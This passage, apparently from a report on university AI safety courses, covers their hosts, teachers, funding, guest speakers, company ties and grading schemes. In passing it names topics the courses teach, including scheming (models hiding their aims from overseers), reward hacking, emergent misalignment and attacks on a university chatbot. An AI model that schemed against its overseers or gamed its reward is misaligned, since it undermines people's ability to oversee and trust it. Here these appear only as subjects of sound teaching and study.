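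Individual pieces of a course are easier to reuse. Hazan replied to Barak with a link to his own reading list and offered his slides. When the Queens College teacher posted the syllabus online, a reader suggested adding a critique of the idea of a singularity, which would have balanced a week of readings by David Chalmers and Marcus Hutter. By 2026 the Fields Institute could direct Liokumovich's students to a textbook by Hendrycks and to lecture notes from other universities.

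Teaching assistants affect how much practical work a course can include. Brown had one in each of his first two years. In the second year, according to the University of Utah syllabus, students did homework in teams of two to four and handed in one copy per team, which must have reduced the marking. Wang had two assistants and also set group homework. Barak had four, and Rinberg thought the course had depended on assistants willing to put in a lot of time. He expected this might matter less in later years, once the course's structure was more settled.

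Students who train models also need computing power. At San Diego, the company Thinking Machines gave students access to Tinker, its model-training service. Wang said this helped make the homework, demonstrations and projects possible, and told students that the sponsor had no influence on grades or content. Harvard reimbursed its students for computing costs. A teacher without a sponsor or a budget can still run a course by assigning written projects. At Stanford, Lamparth accepts literature reviews and policy recommendations as final projects, and students in MS&E338 write opinion, review or research papers.

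A course that keeps returning may eventually get a permanent number. Eugene Bagdasarian's UMass Amherst course on privacy, security and other risks, *COMPSCI 684 Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026), used to be numbered CS 690F. This change suggests that UMass uses 690 plus a letter for courses on trial, in which case Niekum's CS 690S was still on trial in fall 2026. A permanent number makes it easier for a second teacher to take over a course, as professors have done with Stanford's CS 521.

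### Where courses stall

Most of the known difficulties come after the first run. Ten courses in the table started by October 2025, early enough to run again a year later, but only Brown and Lamparth are known to have repeated theirs. Princeton also brought its seminar back, with a different teacher. Niekum's course, which has no known run before 2026, returned after one summer.

Failing to find a later offering is weak evidence that a course has ended, because a teacher may overwrite the old schedule at the same web address or put the new one behind a login. The evidence is clearer for Hazan, whose list of selected past courses includes the safety seminar only once, in fall 2023, and who was teaching theoretical machine learning by spring 2026. Princeton kept offering the subject because Henderson was there to teach it. A department with only one interested professor has nobody to take over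 when that person goes on leave or has to teach something else, and a course listed under a special-topics number does not have to be offered again.

That is unfortunate, because much of the work goes into the first run. Rinberg recalled that the Harvard staff did not always have marking criteria ready when they set an assignment. At Kharagpur, the first assignment was due on 20 February 2026, but the deadline seems to have moved to 28 February and then to 3 March. A teacher who repeats a course can fix such problems and reuse what worked. In his second year, Brown moved a tenth of the grade from homework to the final project. When the recording of Lamparth's first lecture failed in 2025, Stanford students could watch the previous year's.

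### Grants for new courses

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a programme that paid academics to develop courses on any of several topics, including alignment. It wanted an alignment course to discuss the nature of the risks, especially any risk to human survival, then explore relevant technical research and how it related to the problem.

Academics could also propose courses on the long-run effects of advanced AI, such as those on economic growth, and on engineered pandemics and other global catastrophes. They could propose courses on effective altruism, the idea of using reason and evidence to do as much good as possible, or on longtermism, the view that people should give significant weight to the long-term consequences of their actions. The funder welcomed critical approaches to all these topics.

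Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to fund new courses, but it would also pay to turn a course already taught in person into a free online one. Academics in any country could apply, alone or together. They had to send an outline of about a page, some possible readings, a budget and a CV, and estimate how many students would enrol. Other things being equal, Open Philanthropy preferred courses that would attract many students, though it was open to graduate seminars that seemed an especially good fit. Grantees could change the outline later as long as they kept to the topic.

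A grant could cover a teacher's summer salary or a teaching buyout, which compensates a university for releasing a professor from another class. It could also cover graduate assistants and up to $10,000 for guest speakers. The funder would add up to 10% of these direct costs for university overheads. It expected a grant covering a mid-career academic's summer salary or buyout to total roughly $30,000–50,000. The list of permitted uses did not include computing, although applicants could propose other costs. The programme was therefore best suited to a professor who wanted to teach a course but lacked the time to prepare it.

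Brown's grant was at the lower end of this range. According to Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment* (2023), the university received $31,773 in August 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant than usual, $58,141, to the University of Illinois for Ben Levinstein to develop "Computation and Humanity's Future". The course would cover alignment together with other topics in computer science and philosophy, so it is doubtful that alignment was its main subject.

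The programme's list of past grantees has seventeen entries, and only about five are clearly about AI. These include Brown's and Levinstein's courses, Mike X Cohen's course on mechanistic interpretability (working out the computations inside a neural network), and Federico Faroldi's on law, ethics and alignment. Jared Moore received a grant for a course on the philosophy of AI and later gave a guest lecture in Lamparth's CS 120. Many of the other grants went to courses on longtermism or effective altruism. Michael Specter, who later co-led *Safeguarding the Future* at MIT, received funding for two courses.

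Open Philanthropy hoped that grantees would teach their courses at least three times but did not require it. None of the courses in the table has three confirmed runs, although CS 120 would have three if Lamparth's undated spring course was a separate run. Grantees had to send in the syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and a half-page account of how the teaching had gone, along with the final exam or paper if their university allowed it. These reports would be a good source on how new courses fare. The funder encouraged grantees to put their syllabi online, but the rest is not public.

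The programme has since closed, and the funder does not expect to reopen it for the foreseeable future. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving made a more limited offer in a comment on Rinberg's account of the Harvard course. The grantmaker wrote that the funder would be excited to see more universities run the same seminar and might be able to help with administrative costs, but did not name a sum. The comment included a link to a form for faculty and graduate students at research universities.

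Under the old programme, academics proposed their own courses on a wide range of topics, whereas this offer is for people who want to run a version of an existing course. They would start with a public syllabus, recorded lectures and assignments that another class had tried. They would still need a teacher and assistants with time to spare, and a few thousand dollars for administration would not pay for either. It is unclear whether anyone has started a course with this help.

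### Why courses multiplied

The timing fits well with ChatGPT's release having prompted new courses. A professor who decided to teach alignment because of it would often have needed until fall 2023 to schedule a course, and two of the courses in the table began that term. Courses also covered ChatGPT straight away. The University of Utah schedule for fall 2023 included OpenAI's blog post on ChatGPT and homework on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Students at Queens College watched a video that explained ChatGPT.

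But Brown was teaching alignment three months before ChatGPT came out, and the AI Index survey found that the number of AI courses was growing long before then. Safety teaching might have grown somewhat even without ChatGPT, because departments had more AI courses and more people to teach them.

Several teachers' reasons had more to do with progress in AI generally than with one product. In his course description for UMass, Niekum wrote that alignment matters more as AI systems become more capable and people use them more often in real-world settings. Liokumovich wanted students to consider risks that may emerge as systems become more capable and autonomous. Teachers write course descriptions partly to attract students, so the descriptions are imperfect evidence of why a course exists. Still, they are the closest thing to a stated motive for most of the courses in the table, and they are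 consistent with one another.

Student demand was high at Harvard, where 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course. But Barak had already decided to teach the course when they filled in the form, so their interest did not prompt him. Harvard is also a poor guide to demand elsewhere, since few courses have such a well-known teacher or so many prominent guests. Student-run courses like the one at Berkeley are better evidence that demand came first, because students organised them without waiting for a professor. Departments may have responded to this demand, but there is no documented case of one starting a dedicated course for that reason.

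Grants explain very little of the growth. Brown's is the only course in the table that is on Open Philanthropy's list of grantees, and he received the money a year after he first taught it. The grant may have helped him improve or repeat the course, but it could have prompted the first run only if the funder had promised the money long before the award date. Open Philanthropy separately recommended $140,000 for his alignment research. Such funding may also encourage professors to teach the subject, but whether it did so here is unknown. Critch and Russell's Berkeley course was one of eight that the funder listed as courses it admired but had not paid for, so academics were evidently willing to start such courses without its help.

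New research probably shaped the courses more than it caused them. To get into Barak's class, students had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Researchers first reported that effect in early 2025, so nobody could have set the exercise in 2023. But Brown filled much of his fall 2023 term with older work, including ALVINN, a neural network from the late 1980s that learned to steer a vehicle by watching a human driver, and papers from the 2000s on inferring a person's goals from behaviour. A professor who wanted to teach alignment had enough material before the recent surge in research.

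The most likely common cause is the rapid progress of AI, which gave professors a reason to teach the subject, students a reason to take it, and classes models to experiment on. ChatGPT was the most visible part of that progress, but its effect cannot be separated from the rest by dates alone. Proposals for new permanent courses might help clarify its role, because professors usually have to explain in them why a department needs the course. But many of these teachers used a special-topics number and may never have had to write a proposal.

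## Which departments host the courses and who teaches them

Computer science departments host most dedicated AI safety courses. Of 19 courses from 2018 to 2026, twelve are in computer science or computing, and no other field has more than one confirmed course. The total includes every course in the previous section's table, counting Princeton's two seminars as one, plus Stanford's CS 521 and Chad DeChant's Columbia course from 2018, Stanford's MS&E338, Edith Elkind's course at Northwestern, and CIS 7000 at the University of Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania course is confirmed because Aaron Roth lists "The Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment" on his home page as the course he is teaching in fall 2026.

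| Host | Courses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science or computing | Columbia COMS W3995; Harvard CS 2881R; Northwestern COMP_SCI 496; NYU Shanghai CSCI-SHU 205; Penn CIS 7000; Princeton AI Safety & Alignment; Stanford CS 120; Stanford CS 521; Toronto AI Alignment; UC Santa Barbara CMPTGCS 130A; UMass CS 690S; Utah CS 6960 | 12 |
| Data science | UC San Diego DSC 291 | 1 |
| Management science and engineering | Stanford MS&E338 | 1 |
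| Engineering science | Oxford AI Safety and Alignment | 1 |
| Mathematics | Toronto MAT1510 | 1 |
| Philosophy | Queens College Phil 122 | 1 |
| Two departments jointly | None | 0 |
| Host unconfirmed | IIT Kharagpur; Tübingen | 2 |

The Oxford entry is inferred from where Fazl Barez lectured, the Information Engineering Building. The table omits three courses whose host departments are also unconfirmed: Critch and Russell's course at Berkeley, the Turing Seminar in Paris, and Lionel Levine's Mathematics for AI Safety at Cornell. Levine's course would probably be a second entry for mathematics.

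The count may exaggerate computer science's lead, because courses in other departments are harder to find. The Queens College course, for example, was called "Philosophy and The Challenge of the Future", which doesn't mention AI. When a reader complained that the title could mislead students, the teacher replied in *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* that the department fixes its course titles but lets the instructor choose the focus of a non-introductory course. Students had seen a description before they signed up.

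No dedicated course has two confirmed host departments. The nearest cases are policy courses. In fall 2024 Peter Henderson taught an undergraduate course at Princeton on AI, law and public policy, which had course numbers in both public policy and computer science. Stanford lists four teachers for Governing Artificial Intelligence, including the legal scholar Nate Persily and the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo. Ben Levinstein's planned course at the University of Illinois combined computer science with philosophy, but alignment was only one of its topics.

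### What the host department changes

Instructors in a computer science department can assume that students already know how to build the systems they study. Five Colleges lists Scott Niekum's fall 2026 course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst as open only to computer science graduate students, and Niekum recommends strong programming skills and graduate-level machine learning. His students can therefore write and test learning algorithms for homework, and the final project must include a new idea and experimental results.

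At UC San Diego, the data science department hosts the course. Wang spent much of the first three weeks on how deep learning, language models and image generators work. Students then attacked such systems, including TritonGPT, the university's own chatbot. Wang gave one lecture on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person's data. Three more lectures were about watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's output that a detector can recognise later. One lecture covered existential threats. These choices suit a data science department, though they may reflect Wang's own interests just as much.

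MS&E338 is in Stanford's management science and engineering department. Stanford recommends a graduate course in machine learning and a course about agents, which can be in decision analysis or economics. The teachers emphasise formal models of an operator and the AI working for them, much as an economist might model an employer and an employee. One assigned paper, "The Off-Switch Game", is about when a machine that is unsure what its operator wants has reason to let the operator switch it off. The teachers leave out misuse, bias, governance and conflicts between people's preferences.

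Any Oxford student could attend the morning lectures of Barez's week-long course at Oxford, but the afternoon labs were only for doctoral students on the AIMS programme in autonomous and intelligent machines. In the labs they trained small agents in grid worlds, worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and used activation patching, which means replacing part of a network's internal activity to see how the output changes. The Thursday lab was a policy exercise. To pass, the doctoral students had to take part in all four labs and write 1,500 words on one way alignment can fail.

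Yevgeny Liokumovich's course in the Toronto mathematics department has no formal prerequisites, but the reading could be hard for a student without much mathematics. According to the Fields Institute, he draws on probability, geometry, game theory and logic, and one week covers mathematical guarantees that a neural network will behave safely. The whole grade depends on a research project. Liokumovich considers the field unusually open to newcomers because so many of its basic questions are unanswered.

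The philosophy course at Queens College had the widest range of students, with majors from computer science to psychology. Its teacher combined philosophy and AI safety with science, technology and society, a field that studies how technology and social life affect each other. In the weeks on ethics, students read Sheila Jasanoff on responsibility for technological risk, and William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom on the future of humanity, according to *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*.

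By fall 2024 the same teacher was about to teach an AI safety course for the fourth time, according to *Failure modes of teaching AI safety*, which is more often than the previous section's table shows. Many of the students were majoring in psychology or economics, so the teacher advised connecting the material to subjects they already knew. The teacher also recommended starting with the history of AI, because the idea that machines suddenly threaten humanity makes little sense without it. Students might otherwise conclude that disaster is inevitable, or that alignment is a distraction from AI ethics.

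Philosophy students also need to hear opposing views. One reader of the 2023 syllabus pointed out that nearly all the required reading came from people with similar views, and asked whether students would be able to tell an accepted fact from the teacher's best guess. Another reader suggested adding articles by Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks fears of an AI catastrophe are misplaced. The same concern applies to technical courses, but students there can check some of the claims by running experiments.

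### Teachers' fields and ranks

The table lists teachers whose field or rank is on record. Some backgrounds come from the teachers' own accounts and others from the courses they teach.

| Teacher | University | Background | Rank when teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elad Hazan | Princeton | Learning theory, optimisation and control | Faculty, exact rank unconfirmed |
| Boaz Barak | Harvard | Computational complexity; alignment work at OpenAI | Professor |
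| Aaron Roth | Penn | Learning theory, privacy, fairness and game theory | Professor |
| Edith Elkind | Northwestern | Social choice | Professor |
| Yevgeny Liokumovich | Toronto | Mathematics | Professor |
| Yu-Xiang Wang | UC San Diego | Unconfirmed | Professor |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | Robotics | Faculty, exact rank unconfirmed |
| Daniel Brown | Utah | Robot learning | Faculty, exact rank unconfirmed |
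| Scott Niekum | UMass | Learning from human demonstrations and feedback | Professor |
| Peter Henderson | Princeton | Machine learning, law and policy | Professor |
| Fazl Barez | Oxford | Alignment research | Lecturer |
| Max Lamparth | Stanford | Unconfirmed | Postdoctoral fellow |
| Chad DeChant | Columbia | Computer science, philosophy and international relations | Doctoral student |

At least seven of the thirteen were professors. Barez is called a "lecturer", which may mean only that Barez gave lectures that week, rather than held a job with that title. Lamparth had some senior support at Stanford, where CS 120 students could take concerns about inclusion to a Professor Barrett.

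Hazan had taught theoretical machine learning and control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. Roth works on similar theoretical questions, and several of his recent papers are about alignment, including one on giving authority to AI agents whose goals differ from the user's. Barak's background is in computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require. That field includes interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks a much more powerful prover's claims by questioning it. Scalable oversight is a similar problem in which people are the weak verifier.

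Courses differ in how closely they follow the teacher's own field. In *Call for suggestions*, Barak acknowledged the connection to interactive proofs but said he planned to keep his course "very empirical". One reader replied that rigorous experiments need theory too, and that Barak had not taught cryptography in a purely empirical way. Elkind's course at Northwestern, *COMP_SCI 496*, is much closer to her own field. Students study how social choice, the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision, could improve RLHF. They present recent conference papers and then try to extend them. The course is open to doctoral students in computer science, and to others with her permission.

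Roboticists had worked on a version of the alignment problem for years, because a robot that helps someone has to work out what that person wants. Sadigh also teaches Safe and Interactive Robotics at Stanford. In fall 2023 Brown spent two classes on robots that share control with a person and two on interfaces that learn what a user's signals mean. One reading at the University of Utah was about training the controller of an artificial limb. These examples help make alignment concrete, but a person using a robot arm can usually see when it has gone wrong, which is harder for someone checking a long piece of work by a language model.

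Henderson's interest in law is clearest in the governance part of the 2025 seminar at Princeton University. One week's suggested readings included the court case United States v. RealPage and articles on employment law, Amazon's market power and liability for damage caused by AI. Most of the earlier weeks were technical, with topics such as deliberate attacks and interpretability.

Barez is the clearest example of a teacher who comes from alignment research. One reply to Barak's call recommended a 2025 paper by Barez and colleagues, "Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability", on whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer. The categories overlap, though. Barak works on alignment at OpenAI. Roger Grosse, who almost certainly taught the 2024 Toronto course, co-wrote a paper on forecasting rare behaviour in language models, which Henderson put on his reading list.

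### Why they came from other fields

Most professors who could offer a course in 2023 had built their careers before alignment was an established academic subject. The teacher in Toronto wrote in *About This Course* that judging the risks of systems that do not yet exist takes different skills from those computer scientists have spent years developing. Universities had few posts in alignment, and in 2016 Jan Leike had advised doctoral students to build a reputation in an ordinary field first.

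It was also fairly easy to move into AI alignment for people whose existing work applied to it, such as Brown and Elkind. Some, such as Barak, hoped to learn from teaching the subject.

Levine (2023) observed in *Math (education) for AI safety* that many current mathematics majors will become AI engineers, and asked how teachers could get them to think about the ethics of their work. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2024) asked what mathematicians could contribute to AI safety. He used activated random walk, a probability model of randomly moving particles, as a running example to show where language models succeed and fail at reasoning and coding.

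### What guest lecturers add

When teachers from other fields lack first-hand knowledge of a topic, they can invite a specialist to cover it. Barak listed ten guests on the schedule for his fall 2025 course at Harvard. Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr of Anthropic led a session on attacks and security. Its topics included how to protect a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from thieves, who could use them to run a copy. Ziad Reslan of OpenAI discussed content policies and how hard they are to enforce. Few computer science departments have anyone who has done such work for a widely used chatbot.

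The session on deception had guests from outside the big AI companies. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Marius Hobbhahn is from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, or hiding their real aims from the people overseeing them. A Redwood employee had earlier urged Barak to make scheming a fairly large part of the course, but admitted to a bias. Evaluators like Hobbhahn can explain how such tests work in practice, including on models a university could not train itself.

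The guest list for Stanford's CS 120 changed within a year. The fall 2024 schedule listed five guests, without affiliations, on topics such as validation, ethics and technical governance. The fall 2025 schedule listed seven, including two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from Transluce, a non-profit that develops ways to understand and test AI models. The OpenAI guests, Declan Grabb and Andrea Vallone, spoke about AI and mental health. Their slides and recording are unavailable, so teachers elsewhere can make little use of this part of the course. Barak likewise agreed not to record guests who asked him not to.

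The courses draw on a small pool of guest speakers, so students at different universities could hear much the same people describe the field. Carlini was scheduled to speak at Princeton in April 2025, Harvard in September and Stanford in November. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was due to speak at both Oxford and Harvard that autumn. Barak himself was a guest in Henderson's seminar, where he presented deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall its safety rules and reason about them before it answers.

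Some guests come from universities and non-profits. Jaime Fernández Fisac was a guest in Henderson's class on monitoring and control, and his work on safety filters for autonomous machines was among the suggested readings. Oxford's guest day included Yoshua Bengio, from the Université de Montréal and the non-profit LawZero, and Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford. Stanford's older speaker series also drew on other industries, with speakers in 2023 from the driver-assistance company Mobileye and from Stanford Healthcare.

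### Teachers with company ties

Barak splits his time between Harvard, where he is a Catalyst Professor, and OpenAI, where he is on the alignment team. He disclosed the OpenAI job on the course page as a potential conflict of interest. He promised to discuss models from several companies, encouraged students to use them, and told anyone with a concern to contact him, the other staff or the school's administration. He added that he would be very pleased if students went on to work in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

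Some readers were not sure this was enough. One, commenting on the head teaching assistant's account of the course, quoted a statement on OpenAI's alignment blog that the company wants to develop and deploy AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build more capable successors. The reader thought this at least as dangerous as creating mirror-life bacteria, which are made of mirror-image molecules and might evade the body's defences. The reader feared that courses close to a company would ignore such plans and focus on short-term harms that could embarrass it.

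Another reader disagreed, arguing that closeness to OpenAI was acceptable as long as the teacher made clear that working for a leading AI company is controversial and that many reasonable people consider what these companies do highly irresponsible. The reader was fairly confident that Barak's course had handled this well, and was more worried that so few of the most concerned people hold academic posts from which they could teach.

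Barak scheduled a whole class on recursive self-improvement for 9 October, and planned to cover catastrophic risks and companies' policies for scaling up their models responsibly a week later. Most of the readings listed for the self-improvement class are about whether it will happen, how quickly, and what it would do to the economy, and they include an essay arguing against the idea of an "intelligence explosion". A class could spend three hours on these readings without discussing the reader's objection that a company should not be trying to bring self-improvement about.

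His disclosure also leaves out part of what the second reader asked for. In it, he tells students that he works for OpenAI and might be biased, but not that many people object to such work on principle, though he may well have said so in class.

The point about academic posts is harder to test. The teachers' backgrounds partly fit it, since most of the teachers in the table made their careers in other fields. But a background in robotics or learning theory is weak evidence of how worried someone is, and nobody has published a comparison of teachers' level of concern with that of other AI safety researchers.

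Barak discussed the conflict a few weeks into the term, in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025). He wanted a range of speakers so that students would not hear only OpenAI's perspective, but found it easier to get people from OpenAI. He also knew some of the company's work especially well, including deliberative alignment and the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. He was not yet sure how well he was managing the conflict and expected to find out from his students.

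Aaron Scher was surprised that outside speakers were hard to get and suggested cold emails, which in his experience often work in AI safety. Ryan Kidd offered to help. Barak replied that seven guests from outside OpenAI were confirmed, and listed them. He said he had more success getting speakers from OpenAI and knew better who there would suit a particular class. He taught most of the classes himself, partly because he did not want a series of "canned talks" unconnected to what students had already learned.

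The schedule lists eleven guests in all, four of them from OpenAI. Eight of the eleven worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and none came as a representative of another university. Four researchers from three companies shared the class on interpretability, whereas the only guest for the class on AI's economic effects was Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist. An outside economist would have been a useful addition to that class, because OpenAI has a direct interest in how people judge those effects.

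The connection to OpenAI also attracted students. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, written by three students, one said he chose the class partly because Barak was an industry expert, while another wanted a more academic view of the subject. After students tried writing their own model specifications, Barak said some of the discussion might inform his thinking about future changes to OpenAI's specification.

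Like Barak, Roth has ties to companies. He is a research scientist at Resolution, used to be an Amazon Scholar at Amazon Web Services, and has advised Apple and Facebook on privacy and fairness. Wang's course in San Diego had a tie to Thinking Machines, which gave the students free model access.

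## Formats, prerequisites and class sizes

Weekly work on an AI safety course may involve answering quiz questions, discussing a research paper or training a model. Most courses require a project or a longer piece of writing, which counts for between a quarter and all of the grade. Stanford's CS 521 has unusually light requirements, and students could originally pass by attending six talks.

### Lectures and quizzes

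Max Lamparth's CS 120 at Stanford is close to a conventional lecture course. Students attend two classes in most weeks, read papers and some news articles, and have seven days to complete each weekly quiz on the lectures and required reading. According to Stanford, the final project made up a third of the grade in fall 2025, and two peer reviews together made up a twelfth. The quizzes probably accounted for most of the remaining seven-twelfths, and so counted for more than the project.

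Lamparth uses the quizzes to get students started on their projects. The sixth helps them find a topic, and he makes the later ones smaller. For the project, students must find related work beyond the reading list, and they can ask the staff to match them with a partner. In 2024 Stanford scheduled ordinary lectures up to the last week. In 2025 students could use the final two classes to work on their projects and get feedback.

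This format can handle a large class, because staff can mark short quizzes quickly and a lecture takes no longer to prepare for 200 people than for 20. The quizzes show whether students are keeping up, but students complete them in their own time, so a good score may partly reflect help from friends or a chatbot. The project need not be practical, so a student can do well without running an experiment.

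### Student presentations

Roger Grosse's alignment course at the University of Toronto combined lectures with student presentations. The university's *Past Courses* lists it in winter 2024 as CSC2547, "Topics in Machine Learning".

Students presented the topics that the published literature covered well, and Grosse lectured on the rest. Many of the ideas he wanted to teach concerned idealised systems, such as a planner that always finds the best course of action. He explained in *About This Course* that one can often state precisely how such a system would behave, then question the assumptions and see whether the conclusions change. A student would find it hard to build a clear talk on this from scattered online posts. Grosse thanked the class for being "the guinea pigs" and warned that the course's organisation would be very experimental.

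Students in Grosse's course at the University of Toronto had two written homeworks, a paper presentation and a final project. Class met on Monday mornings in a slot of nearly three hours, which Grosse reserved in case discussion ran over. He had to write many lectures from scratch, though students did much of the preparation in the presentation weeks. A presentation is good evidence of how well a student understands one paper, but written homework is more useful for assessing their understanding of the rest of the course.

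In MS&E 318, Constrained and Safe AI, students do even more of the teaching. According to Stanford University's *Course Requirements* (2026), students who lead a discussion prepare a 30-minute talk, two quiz questions on the paper, and either a class activity or discussion questions. This work counts for 30% of the grade.

### Structured debates

Peter Henderson's spring 2025 seminar at Princeton University met for almost three hours on Wednesdays. Each meeting usually began with a short lecture or a guest, followed by two debates of 30 to 45 minutes, each on one or two research papers. Every student had to take part in two debates during the term.

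Before class, the audience wrote a few sentences on what they liked and disliked about each paper and gave it a score of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, as if reviewing it for a conference. A presenter then summarised the paper in at most eight minutes. Two proponents argued for accepting it and two critics criticised it. Henderson wanted precise criticism, so a critic who found the experiments unconvincing had to say which ones were missing. The proponents replied, for example by pointing to a section that already dealt with the problem, and after several rounds the whole class joined in. The audience then scored the paper again, and the staff shared both sets of scores.

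The debates were worth 35% of the grade. Participation was worth 15% and included at least four written responses to papers, which Henderson and his two teaching assistants graded for effort and thoughtfulness rather than correctness. The remaining 50% was for a project done in teams of two or three.

Unlike a quiz, a debate tests whether a student can find a real weakness in a paper or defend its method under challenge. A lower score in the second vote is harder to interpret, because the critics may have found a serious flaw or may simply have been better speakers. Two appearances are also a small sample on which to base a third of a student's grade. Staff have less lecture writing to do, but they have to maintain sign-up sheets, publish new forms each week and approve papers that students suggest.

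### Lecture notes written during the term

The teachers of MS&E338, a Stanford course on aligning superintelligence, write their notes as the course progresses and ask students for comments. Five sets are online. The first two cover reinforcement learning and the interface between an operator and an AI agent. The third covers reward hacking, where a system gets a high reward by exploiting flaws in how its designers defined success. The last two cover an agent that is uncertain about its reward and one that has to learn it.

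This is a lot of work for the teachers, who have to settle the definitions and mathematics in time for each class. But another university can use the notes without the original teachers. Students also see a theory while it is still unfinished, and their questions may improve it.

The written project gives students room to develop an argument, but a teacher may find it hard to compare a good opinion essay with a modest new theorem. It is unclear whether students also solve problem sets, because the staff share the detailed assignments only with enrolled students and auditors.

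### Weekly homework on donated computing

Yu-Xiang Wang's DSC 291 at UC San Diego had the most regular practical work. Students did eight homework assignments in groups of four, with one due each Saturday and each worth 5% of the grade. They had donated access to Tinker, a service for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). Without such a service, students would need access to expensive chips to fine-tune all but the smaller models.

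Students also did practical work in class. In one session they programmed an attack on an image classifier, using gradient descent to find changes to a picture that would make the model misclassify it. Students added a paragraph on the week's reading to a log and could earn a bonus of up to 5% by giving a presentation. Wang listed 16 presentations on the schedule.

The project was worth 25% of the grade. Teams handed in a two-page proposal in October, gave a five-minute update in November, and presented their results on 8 December at a small symposium with outside keynote speakers. Four days before the symposium, students sat a closed-book quiz on the whole course, also worth 25%.

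The homework tests whether students can make something work, which reading courses don't test. A group of four may include someone who did very little, but the closed-book quiz partly corrects for this because students answer it alone. The format is also a lot of work for the staff, who had to produce a new assignment almost every week.

### Five days at Oxford

Fazl Barez taught his October 2025 course in a single week. From Monday to Thursday, it had three hours of lectures each morning and three hours of labs each afternoon, and Friday was for guest speakers. The doctoral students who took the labs had about 30 hours of teaching, and other Oxford students, who did not take the labs, had about 18.

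A one-week course is easier to fit around a researcher's other work than a term-long one, but it needs more teaching staff at once. Barez had three teaching assistants and two guest tutors. The doctoral students started their 1,500-word reports during the labs, after finishing the day's exercises, and Oxford set the deadline for midnight the following Monday.

Barez could therefore check that students had done the exercises and could explain one way alignment fails, but not how they handled a project that went wrong and needed a second attempt. Students also had little time to absorb the material on training methods before moving on the next day to the internal workings of a network.

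### An undergraduate course without code

Most of these teachers work at research universities, but Michael Wollowski taught "Impact of AI" (CSSE 490) in fall 2024 at Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, a small engineering college in Indiana that concentrates on undergraduate teaching. He told students that they would probably write no code and would instead do "a lot of deep thinking and discussing issues", according to the college's *CSSE 490* (2024).

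The course is a borderline case under the subject test. Early classes covered alignment and how to control AGI, evaluate it and reduce its risks. Later ones covered warfare, surveillance, relationships with chatbots, and work. Wollowski warned that some of the material might be disturbing and asked students to keep "a strong mental attitude".

The course at Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology set aside 15 of its 40 scheduled days for students to present papers or projects. Each student gave about six presentations with a partner, which counted for 30% of the grade. Participation counted for 10% and the project for 60%. The project went through a short pitch, a proposal, an update and a final presentation. In place of a scientific paper, Wollowski was willing to accept creative work that explained AI's possible future to the public.

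A single professor can run this format cheaply and without computing power. It suits questions with no settled answer, and the repeated presentations give students several chances to improve a weak project. It cannot show whether a student can test a safety method. The college has since given the subject a more secure place. Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Degrees* lists CSSE 316, AI Safety, among the ethics courses for its AI major. Wollowski's course may have led to CSSE 316, but the link is unconfirmed.

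### What the grades measure

The table groups the grade weights for eight courses. The quiz figures for the two Stanford courses are what is left after subtracting the other parts from the total, so they may include something else, such as attendance.

| Course | Project | Presentations, reading, reviews and participation | Homework | Quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto MAT1510, 2026 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
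| Stanford MS&E 318, 2026 | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Rose-Hulman CSSE 490, 2024 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Princeton COS 598A, 2025 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| UMass CS 690S, 2026 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Stanford CS 120, 2025 | 33% | 8% | 0% | 58% |
| Utah CS 6960, 2022 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| UC San Diego DSC 291, 2025 | 25% | 10% | 40% | 25% |

A project is the only part that all eight courses share. Projects suit a field with so many open problems, and several teachers hope for publishable results. At UMass, Scott Niekum asks for about half a conference paper's worth of work. But a grade based mainly on a project is a poor measure of how much of the syllabus a student has learned. A team may also discover too late that its idea was poor. Henderson reduced this risk by grading a proposal in early March, two months before the final paper was due. Students wrote the proposal as a short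 grant application, with a hypothesis, a plan for testing it and a list of likely obstacles.

Niekum checks students' reading far more closely than most instructors do. Before each class, students write a critique of every assigned paper, covering its contribution, how it differs from earlier work, a strength, a weakness, a question for discussion and an idea for follow-up research. With 23 classes and usually two papers for each, a student could write more than 40 critiques in a term, even after using the three permitted skips. Niekum has one teaching assistant, so a class of a hundred would be hard to run this way unless the marking were very light.

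AI tools have made written work less reliable as evidence of what a student knows. Niekum lets students use generative AI for everything except short in-class quizzes. According to UMass, the quizzes test basic knowledge of the readings and homework, and students who have not relied too heavily on AI should need no extra study. Students therefore have a reason to understand work that a chatbot could have done for them, and Niekum does not have to police how they did it. Wollowski went further and encouraged students to use AI, provided they acknowledged it. In his course, presentations and class discussion had to show what students understood, as Niekum's quizzes do. Wang's closed-book quiz has a similar effect, although he gives it only once, at the end of term.

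### Prerequisites

Courses differ most in how much machine learning they expect. The table covers ten whose entry requirements are public.

| Course | Level | Expected preparation | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queens College Phil 122 | Undergraduate | No AI and little philosophy | Nobody on academic grounds |
| MIT C42 | Open to all | Basic algorithms and probability help | Nobody formally |
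| Amherst COSC-227 | Undergraduate | One introductory computer science course | Students with other majors, if the class is full |
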